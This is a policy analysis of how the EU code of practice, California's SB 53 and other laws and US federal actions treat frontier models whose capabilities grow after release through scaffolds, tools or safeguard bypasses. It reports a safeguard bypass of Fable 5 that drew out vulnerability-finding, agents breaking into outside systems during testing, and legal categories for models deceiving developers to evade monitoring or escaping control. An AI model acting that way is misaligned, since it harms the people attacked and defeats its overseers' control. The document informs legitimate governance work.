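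The code's six-month rule sets a fixed timetable, which OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies lack. But companies that release stronger models every few months may rarely reach the deadline, because each model soon stops being one of their most capable. The provider must keep monitoring the older model and reassess it if grounds arise, but reassessment then depends on somebody noticing those grounds.

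### A provider adds computer use

Suppose a provider released a model in March that could write text and run code. In July it wants to add computer use without changing the weights, so that the model can read a screen, move the mouse and type into any program.

Under the code, the version with computer use is still the same model, so the provider doesn't start a new Model Report but has to decide whether the tool undermines the safety case in the existing one. The code lists computer use among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk and names access to additional tools as an example of a material change, so the provider would need a good argument for treating the change as immaterial.

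If the change is material, the provider must finish the full assessment before customers get the tool. It might start with new scenarios, such as an agent that logs into a company's internal systems with stolen passwords. Its staff and outside evaluators would then test the model with the tool and a suitable scaffold. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so the provider should allow at least a month. The provider would then compare the results with its risk tiers, add its safety margin and, if necessary, limit what the tool can do. After approving the updated report, it would have five business days to send it to the AI Office.

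A provider that planned ahead might have less to do. The code requires the original tests to match the model's expected use, including any integrations the provider was planning or considering. If the provider tested the model with computer use in March and allowed for it in the safety case, the July launch may not undermine that case. This gives companies a reason to test future products early, but it could also tempt them to rely on a four-month-old test that used a prototype, even if the finished tool works much better.

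The code deals with this case fairly well because the provider controls the change, knows about it in advance and can't offer it until the assessment is complete. OpenAI followed a similar order with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

### An outsider publishes a better scaffold

Now suppose the provider changes nothing, but a programmer publishes a scaffold that makes the model better at breaking into computer networks. As in the earlier worked example, the model now completes 55 of 100 hacking tasks instead of 46, which puts it over the danger threshold once the provider adds its safety margin.

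The provider first has to find out that a new scaffold has improved the model. It might see the scaffold in a software repository, hear about it from an outside evaluator or notice a change in the requests reaching its servers. Its own light tests, even when run on time, will miss the improvement if they still use the old scaffold.

Once the provider knows this, it could have several grounds for an update: people are building the model into a new kind of system, the testing method has improved, and the original result now looks too low. It would have to repeat the full assessment within a reasonable time.

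The code doesn't define that period. Suppose the programmer publishes the scaffold on 1 March and the provider notices it three weeks later. The provider then spends a week on quick tests, six weeks on a full assessment and a week on internal approval. If it takes all five business days it is allowed for sending the report, the AI Office receives it around 24 May, twelve weeks after publication. Each step seems reasonable, but attackers could use the scaffold from the day it was published.

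The provider can act before May. The code requires it to adjust its safeguards continuously in response to tests and monitoring, and to take appropriate measures if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. It could start blocking more hacking requests in the first week, or limit access to vetted customers. But it has no explicit duty to suspend sales during the reassessment, and it could argue that it didn't know whether the risks were unacceptable until it had finished.

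If somebody used the scaffold in a serious cyberattack, the provider would have to send an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much tighter than the code's flexible deadline for responding to a new capability that could cause such harm.

Safeguards added to an open-weight model after a reassessment wouldn't reach copies that people had already downloaded, so the provider needs a larger safety margin at release.

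### Who decides what is reasonable

Terms such as "reasonable grounds", "materially" and "reasonable amount of time" leave the first decision about an update to the provider. The provider has a reason to decide against one, because a full assessment costs money and may force it to restrict a product.

Flexible terms have advantages, however. A fixed deadline could make testers hurry, as Anthropic found with its original three-month rule. Requiring a full assessment for every new scaffold would also be unworkable, since outsiders constantly publish new ones and most make little difference.

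When an outside development calls for an update, the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the grounds for it. A provider that monitors its models badly will tend to learn of problems later, and so have a later deadline. Poor monitoring would break the code, but the AI Office would have to show that the monitoring was inadequate. The office can ask to see how the provider reached its decisions, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions on risk and provide evidence of them on request.

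A narrow reading of "capabilities" could create another gap. A provider might argue that the outside programmer improved a system containing the model but left the model itself unchanged. New uses and better testing methods could still require an update, but the first exception to the six-month rule depends only on changes to the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools. On this reading, a provider could skip the six-monthly report after somebody else had made its model much more useful to hackers.

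The code's wording gives the AI Office good grounds to reject that argument. Its examples of changes in capability include additional tools and increased inference compute, neither of which alters the weights. Signatories also agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

The third exception to the six-month rule applies to a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The exception also requires that the provider foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm and knows of no difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk.

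The provider of such a model also need not arrange an outside evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. This exemption lets skilled testers concentrate on the most capable models. The provider must still update the report when there are reasonable grounds.

The comparison depends on lightweight benchmarks, which may not show how much each model could gain from a scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues found that two models with similar scores in one setting can differ greatly in another. The code partly allows for this by requiring a sufficiently wide safety margin in the comparison.

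The reference model may never have gone through a full assessment under the code, because any model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the provider knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. New techniques are especially likely to undermine an old judgement that a model's risks are acceptable. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or bring the newer, exempted model under the full rules. A scaffold that made the reference model dangerous could make the newer model dangerous too, and outside evaluators might still have no guaranteed access to the newer model during those six months.

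### Companies outside the code and reports outside public view

The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek appears on the list, although both have released widely used open-weight models.

Companies that haven't signed the code must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in another way. They haven't promised to update their reports every six months or to give outside evaluators free access. In practice, the AI Office may judge them by similar standards. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of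 compliance with the Act.

The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, apart from those that national security laws require. But a company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The same conditions apply to updates.

There is good reason for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how testers drew hacking skills out of a model could help criminals do the same. But an outsider who knows of a better scaffold usually can't tell whether the provider has already tested it. It isn't clear whether any company has published a summary of an updated Model Report. Even if none has, companies may have done reassessments and sent the updates to the AI Office in confidence.

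### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus later postponed other parts of the law. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026.

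SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported in July 2025 that the rules would become enforceable for existing models in 2027, later than for new ones. For another year, the AI Office may therefore be unable to enforce the rules on a model released in 2024, while people continue to write better scaffolds for it.

The European Commission can now demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Detailed rules followed on 10 August in the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission's testers can ask for a model's weights, source code and the same level of access as the provider's own staff. They can also have the provider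 switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

These powers partly make up for the code's reliance on providers. If a provider ignored the scaffold in the second example, the AI Office could obtain access and run the tests itself. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

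The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of released models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The last two closely match the code's rules on post-market monitoring. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond.

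Some of this activity followed security incidents at AI companies. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

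The incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Office's authority. That objection should not apply to a demand to reassess a model already on sale. The first major dispute may therefore settle how the Act applies inside laboratories but leave open what "reasonable grounds" means for a released model.

The AI Office has other ways to learn about new capabilities. It has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other people's models. A Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts can request information and formally alert the Office to systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An expert who saw the new scaffold could raise it with the Office without relying on the model's provider.

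The AI Office then needs staff with time to investigate. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the experts who led its drafting recommended increasing the office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI developments and considering what they meant for the office's work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff by the end of July 2026. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

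## Frontier AI statutes in US states and East Asia

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents. Unlike the EU code, the act does not require developers to update a safety report when an outside development undermines the report. Governor Newsom signed the act in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the first US state statute directed at frontier developers. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

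### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. As in the EU, further training by the developer after release can therefore bring a model under the stricter rules.

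Under California's SB 53, a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations is therefore probably not a frontier developer. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule or of SB 1047's category of model derivatives, so probably nobody would have to publish a report on the modified version.

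Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report on each model and report incidents.

The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or evading the control of its developer or user.

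This definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software, such as a scaffold, only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. An agent's model chooses the actions, so its contribution would usually be easy to show. The condition about human oversight could exclude more cases. If a criminal gang ran a hacking scaffold and approved each step, its attack might not count under the cyberattack category, however much damage it did.

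### What sets off each duty

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Deploying a model means making it available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The drafters therefore expected customers to connect models to other software, but the duty to report arises when the developer makes a version available, and the developer doesn't have to report again if a customer writes a better scaffold a year later.

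The table applies this duty and the others to four sources of later gains.

| Part of SB 53 | New scaffold | New tool | Larger inference budget | Outsider's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute counted towards 10^26 | No | Only any further training by the developer | No | Not for the original developer |
| Transparency report | Only if the developer supplies it and this makes the version "substantially modified" | Same as for a scaffold | Same as for a scaffold | Only if the outsider is itself a frontier developer |
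| Yearly framework review | Due anyway | Due anyway | Due anyway | Due anyway |
| Summary of risks from internal use | At the next regular date, if the developer has assessed the effect | Same as for a scaffold | Same as for a scaffold | No |
| Critical safety incident report | Only after an incident | Only after an incident | Only after an incident | Unclear, even after an incident |

The yearly review covers the developer's frontier AI framework, a published document describing its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could improve its testing rules every year without applying them to any model already in use.

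Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Staff at AI companies may have better scaffolds and more computing power than customers, so the summaries could give the state early notice of what a model will later be able to do outside the company. But the summaries don't have to cover misuse by customers, and outside researchers can't request them because they are exempt from California's public records law.

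Incident reports come closest to a duty that responds to events after release. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

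A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before a model has caused any harm. An analysis for a California Assembly committee records that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". If an outsider published a scaffold that raised a model's score from 46 to 55 hacking tasks out of 100, as in the earlier example, the EU code would probably require the developer to reassess the model. Under SB 53, the developer could confirm the new score without telling anyone. Even a real attack that did $300 million of damage would probably not meet the definition if nobody was hurt.

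SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but doesn't specify whether a copy that somebody else has downloaded and fine-tuned is still the developer's model. Even if it is, the developer might not find out about the incident.

### What counts as "substantially modified"

SB 53 doesn't define how much a model must change before an update requires a transparency report. Instead, each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides this. The law also doesn't define "material modification", the term it uses for changes to the framework itself, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted soon after the law passed.

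A developer could argue that only further training modifies a model. The definition of a frontier model supports this, because it lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications". But the statute also defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" with some level of autonomy, and describes weights as parameters within it. That wording supports a broader reading, under which a developer may substantially modify its model by giving it control of a computer, even if the weights don't change.

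Developers' own documents don't settle what counts as "substantially modified". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its framework under SB 53, doesn't use the phrase. It says OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. OpenAI promises to update a model's report after a material change in capability, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. The framework's examples of such changes include further training and integrations "into OpenAI's systems", whereas the EU code also covers integration into other companies' systems.

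The limitation to EU models may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI sells many of the same models in Europe and California. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. OpenAI included its European promises in that framework, so they may be enforceable in California too, although nobody appears to have tested this argument.

xAI's approach changed during the law's first six months. Its first framework under SB 53, from xAI (2025), relied on models' basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks, because outside tests had found its models less capable than human professionals. The company said it would reassess this risk "in future releases", which tied the next assessment to the next model. The version from xAI (2026), in force since 30 June, promises a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It also lists events after which the company may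 run smaller tests:

- the release of an updated model;
- a serious incident;
- a use of the model, or an integration into xAI's systems, that materially increases risk;
- any other reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed.

The last item could cover an outsider's scaffold. The June framework also recognises that models inside "agentic harnesses" (scaffolds) can already give attackers meaningful help. But the company says only that it "may" run the smaller tests, so the yearly assessment is the firmer commitment.

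Anthropic's proposal for a federal law uses similar language. Developers would update their published test results "if models are substantially modified", but the proposal doesn't explain what would qualify. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the document that California law requires. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the three-to-six-month timetable for reports on every released model, as voluntary. California could enforce that timetable through the duty to follow a published framework only if the compliance framework repeats it. The state could still act if Anthropic made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

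### Disputes about compliance in 2026

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. One accusation, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI placed in its "High" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) described a further dispute in September. OpenAI's new framework sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and also discusses harmful manipulation. The Midas Project found that OpenAI had not published tiers for the preview or full version of GPT-5.6, or for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident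 it had complied.

OpenAI may have a defence in its own wording. Its framework commits it to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The law depends heavily on what each company writes. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking a precise promise, so it takes less risk by making a vague one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

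These disputes all concern newly released models. An outsider can easily notice a missing risk tier on the day a company publishes its report. It's much harder for them to show that a company should have reported on an update, because they would need to know what had changed and which changes the company considers substantial.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York was already considering its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one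 has occurred, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois has followed the same model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes the laws in all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would help the state respond to an attack that used a new scaffold, but it runs only from when the developer identifies an incident, so the state gets no earlier warning that the scaffold has made an attack possible. To the extent that New York and Illinois have copied California's reporting rules, they have also left developers to decide which updates are large enough to report.

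### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with a decree that filled in many of its details. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by the decree that matches California's. Companies responsible for these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's lifecycle, and must be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

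Article 32 is broader than SB 53 in two ways. Its duty continues after release, and it concerns an AI system, a term that more naturally includes the tools and scaffold around a model. A company that adds a new tool to its own agent would struggle to argue that the tool lies outside the system's lifecycle. But Article 32 doesn't name any event that requires a new assessment. As in California, extra inference compute doesn't count towards the threshold.

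China regulates services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under the algorithm rules cited in the measures, a provider must update its filing within ten working days if the registered information changes. Older rules on security assessments also require a new assessment when a provider adds relevant functions, or when new technology significantly changes the service's potential to influence or mobilise the public.

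A provider that added a web-browsing tool to a chatbot might therefore need a new assessment even if the model's weights stayed the same. A company that builds a public chatbot on someone else's model is also a provider, with its own duties. China's rules cover modified products better than SB 53 does here. But the assessments deal largely with prohibited content and political influence, so a scaffold that made a model better at hacking wouldn't necessarily require a new one. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover someone who runs a downloaded model privately.

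### Whether disclosure laws should stay light

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and others check the claims. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Later capability gains give this argument some support, since a 2024 law that listed dangerous scaffolds or set a fixed inference budget would have needed rewriting within months.

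In *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the case for gathering evidence first. They write that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while delay may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. The study is meant to guide the officials who implement the law, and one of the study's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

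The study identifies several early decisions that will shape the results, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. The required level of detail matters for modified models. If officials accept a framework that only promises to report significant changes, nobody can check whether a company has applied its own test of what is significant. A developer could instead commit to filing a new report whenever it adds a tool that lets the model act on other computers, or whenever the model's score on a standard set of hacking tasks rises by more than five points.

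Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Better incident reports would help show how people misuse released models, but would reveal less about models that have become more dangerous and haven't yet caused serious harm. The researchers expect many other governments to want incident reports too, along with confidence that models have undergone appropriate safety tests before deployment.

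The main difficulty with waiting for evidence is that most of the public evidence SB 53 requires is published on the day of release. If a company releases a model in January, publishes its test results, and sells the model unchanged for two years, the public gets one set of results, from before any outsider had worked with the model. Measuring how much capability people had added after six months or a year would take results from those dates, which SB 53 doesn't require. Legislators could therefore wait a long time for evidence that one test isn't enough.

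A modest amendment could reduce this problem without setting any safety standard. California could require large developers to update the transparency report for each widely used frontier model once a year, stating which scaffolds and token budgets they had tried, or that they had done no new tests. Limiting the requirement to widely used models would save staff time.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the law "lacks updateability". The advocacy group notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, so it can correct an outdated law fairly easily. The group is mainly concerned about copying SB 53 at the federal level, where it wants agencies to be able to set standards and enforce them.

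SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the term "substantially modified". The department must also consider whether companies can tell that the law will apply to them before they begin to train or deploy a model. This makes the law predictable, but it favours measures such as training compute over those that depend on how people later use the model.

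Pressure for stronger rules grew in SB 53's first year. In August 2026 OpenAI argued that California should amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed later that month, and state agencies then worked with a group of experts on further recommendations.

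The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists recommendations, published on 18 November, that go well beyond disclosure. They include baseline standards set by the state; independent testing throughout training, development and deployment; wider incident reporting; and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to develop its own successors.

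Independent testing during deployment could supply the evidence that SB 53 doesn't collect, if legislators take "deployment" to mean the whole time a model is in use and testers keep adopting new scaffolds. If legislators take it to mean the day a model goes on sale, the state would get better tests at release, but no one would have to repeat them. A shutdown order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

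## Federal testing and withdrawal in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53, but during 2026 federal agencies came to test many advanced models before release, mostly by agreement with the developers. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after release because of new evidence about their safeguards.

### The May agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the government. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before public release, "as well as post-deployment assessment and other research". By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them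 on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none.

Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. CAISI could therefore test a model using some of the restricted data and expertise that Goemans and colleagues think companies can't use in their own tests.

By mentioning assessment after deployment, the announcement goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, which required testing only for new models. But it includes no timetable for a second test and no event that would require one. The count of 40 tests doesn't separate those done before release from those done after, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI has ever retested an old model with a new scaffold. NIST presents any product improvements that result from testing as voluntary.

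### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order on advanced AI set up a second route. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Thirty days is the maximum, and the release to partners may come well before the public release, though some news reports described the period as at least 30 days before public release.

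The order contains no provision on updates, new tools or retesting. Agencies must "maintain" the benchmarking process, so they may improve the tests, but nothing requires them to run the improved tests on models already in use. If a model scored below the NSA's threshold at release and a new scaffold lifted it above the threshold six months later, the NSA could perhaps designate it then, but the designation would achieve little. Its main consequences are early government access and a say in which partners get the model first, and both would come too late.

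The same section of the order specifies that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used a different law to require licences for two new models.

### Why the government withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, which passed questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

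On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The model had not changed in those three days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report, and this new evidence about the safeguards led it to withdraw the model. But how to respond to the evidence was a policy decision, and no published standard determined how serious a bypass had to be before the government would withdraw a model.

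Accounts of the evidence differ. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown draws on public reporting to describe a concern that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic considered the bypass far less serious. It found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the danger, and on the day it arrived Anthropic had received only verbal evidence.

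Officials had a reasonable case for acting first, because they had just learned of a way to bypass the safeguards around one of the strongest hacking models and couldn't immediately know how far the problem extended. Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so withdrawing models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. I think reassessing Fable 5 is much easier to defend than withdrawing it before anyone had compared what the bypass allowed with what other models could do. Under the EU code, similar evidence could have obliged Anthropic to reassess the model, but the company might have been able to keep selling it in the meantime.

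### What changed before access returned

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. It argued that the Amazon technique had reached only this margin of harmless requests. A more serious bypass would unlock a particular harmful task, and the worst kind, a "universal" bypass, would unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by the end of June.

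Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI also held this view of the old safeguards, the restriction may have achieved little beyond closing one minor route.

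Access returned in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter mentioned no change for Fable 5, and that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. For a few days, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public couldn't use the more restricted one. This makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about who had access. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went back to a set of US organisations, while talks continued about its other partners.

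Anthropic then promised to tell the government about significant bypasses and share any new safeguards for independent testing. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. Anthropic said the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion.

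A scale like this could give the government a clearer basis for withdrawing a model. But both promises concern ways around the safeguards, so they might not apply if someone wrote a scaffold that made the model better at a task it was already allowed to do.

### The use of export controls

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers items that might reach military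 intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither provision fits the case neatly. The second concerns certain countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter didn't identify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

More basically, Anthropic may not be exporting anything when a foreigner uses its model, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. The government could reply that users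 can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations exclude compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In July the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

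Export controls also suited the danger poorly because a bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have complied with the letter by keeping Fable 5 available only to Americans, without fixing the weakness. The power to restrict exports also worked only because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the servers.

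Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control with technical criteria for the models the department is concerned about. Developers would then know in advance what might lead to a restriction. If the criteria covered a model together with its tools, they could also apply to an old model that had become more capable. The June letters contained no such criteria and no schedule for later tests.

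### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to officials for about a month. At the government's request, it initially limited access to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company's participation, and that OpenAI had expected a less strict staggered release. OpenAI objected to making this the normal process for releasing models. It released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July.

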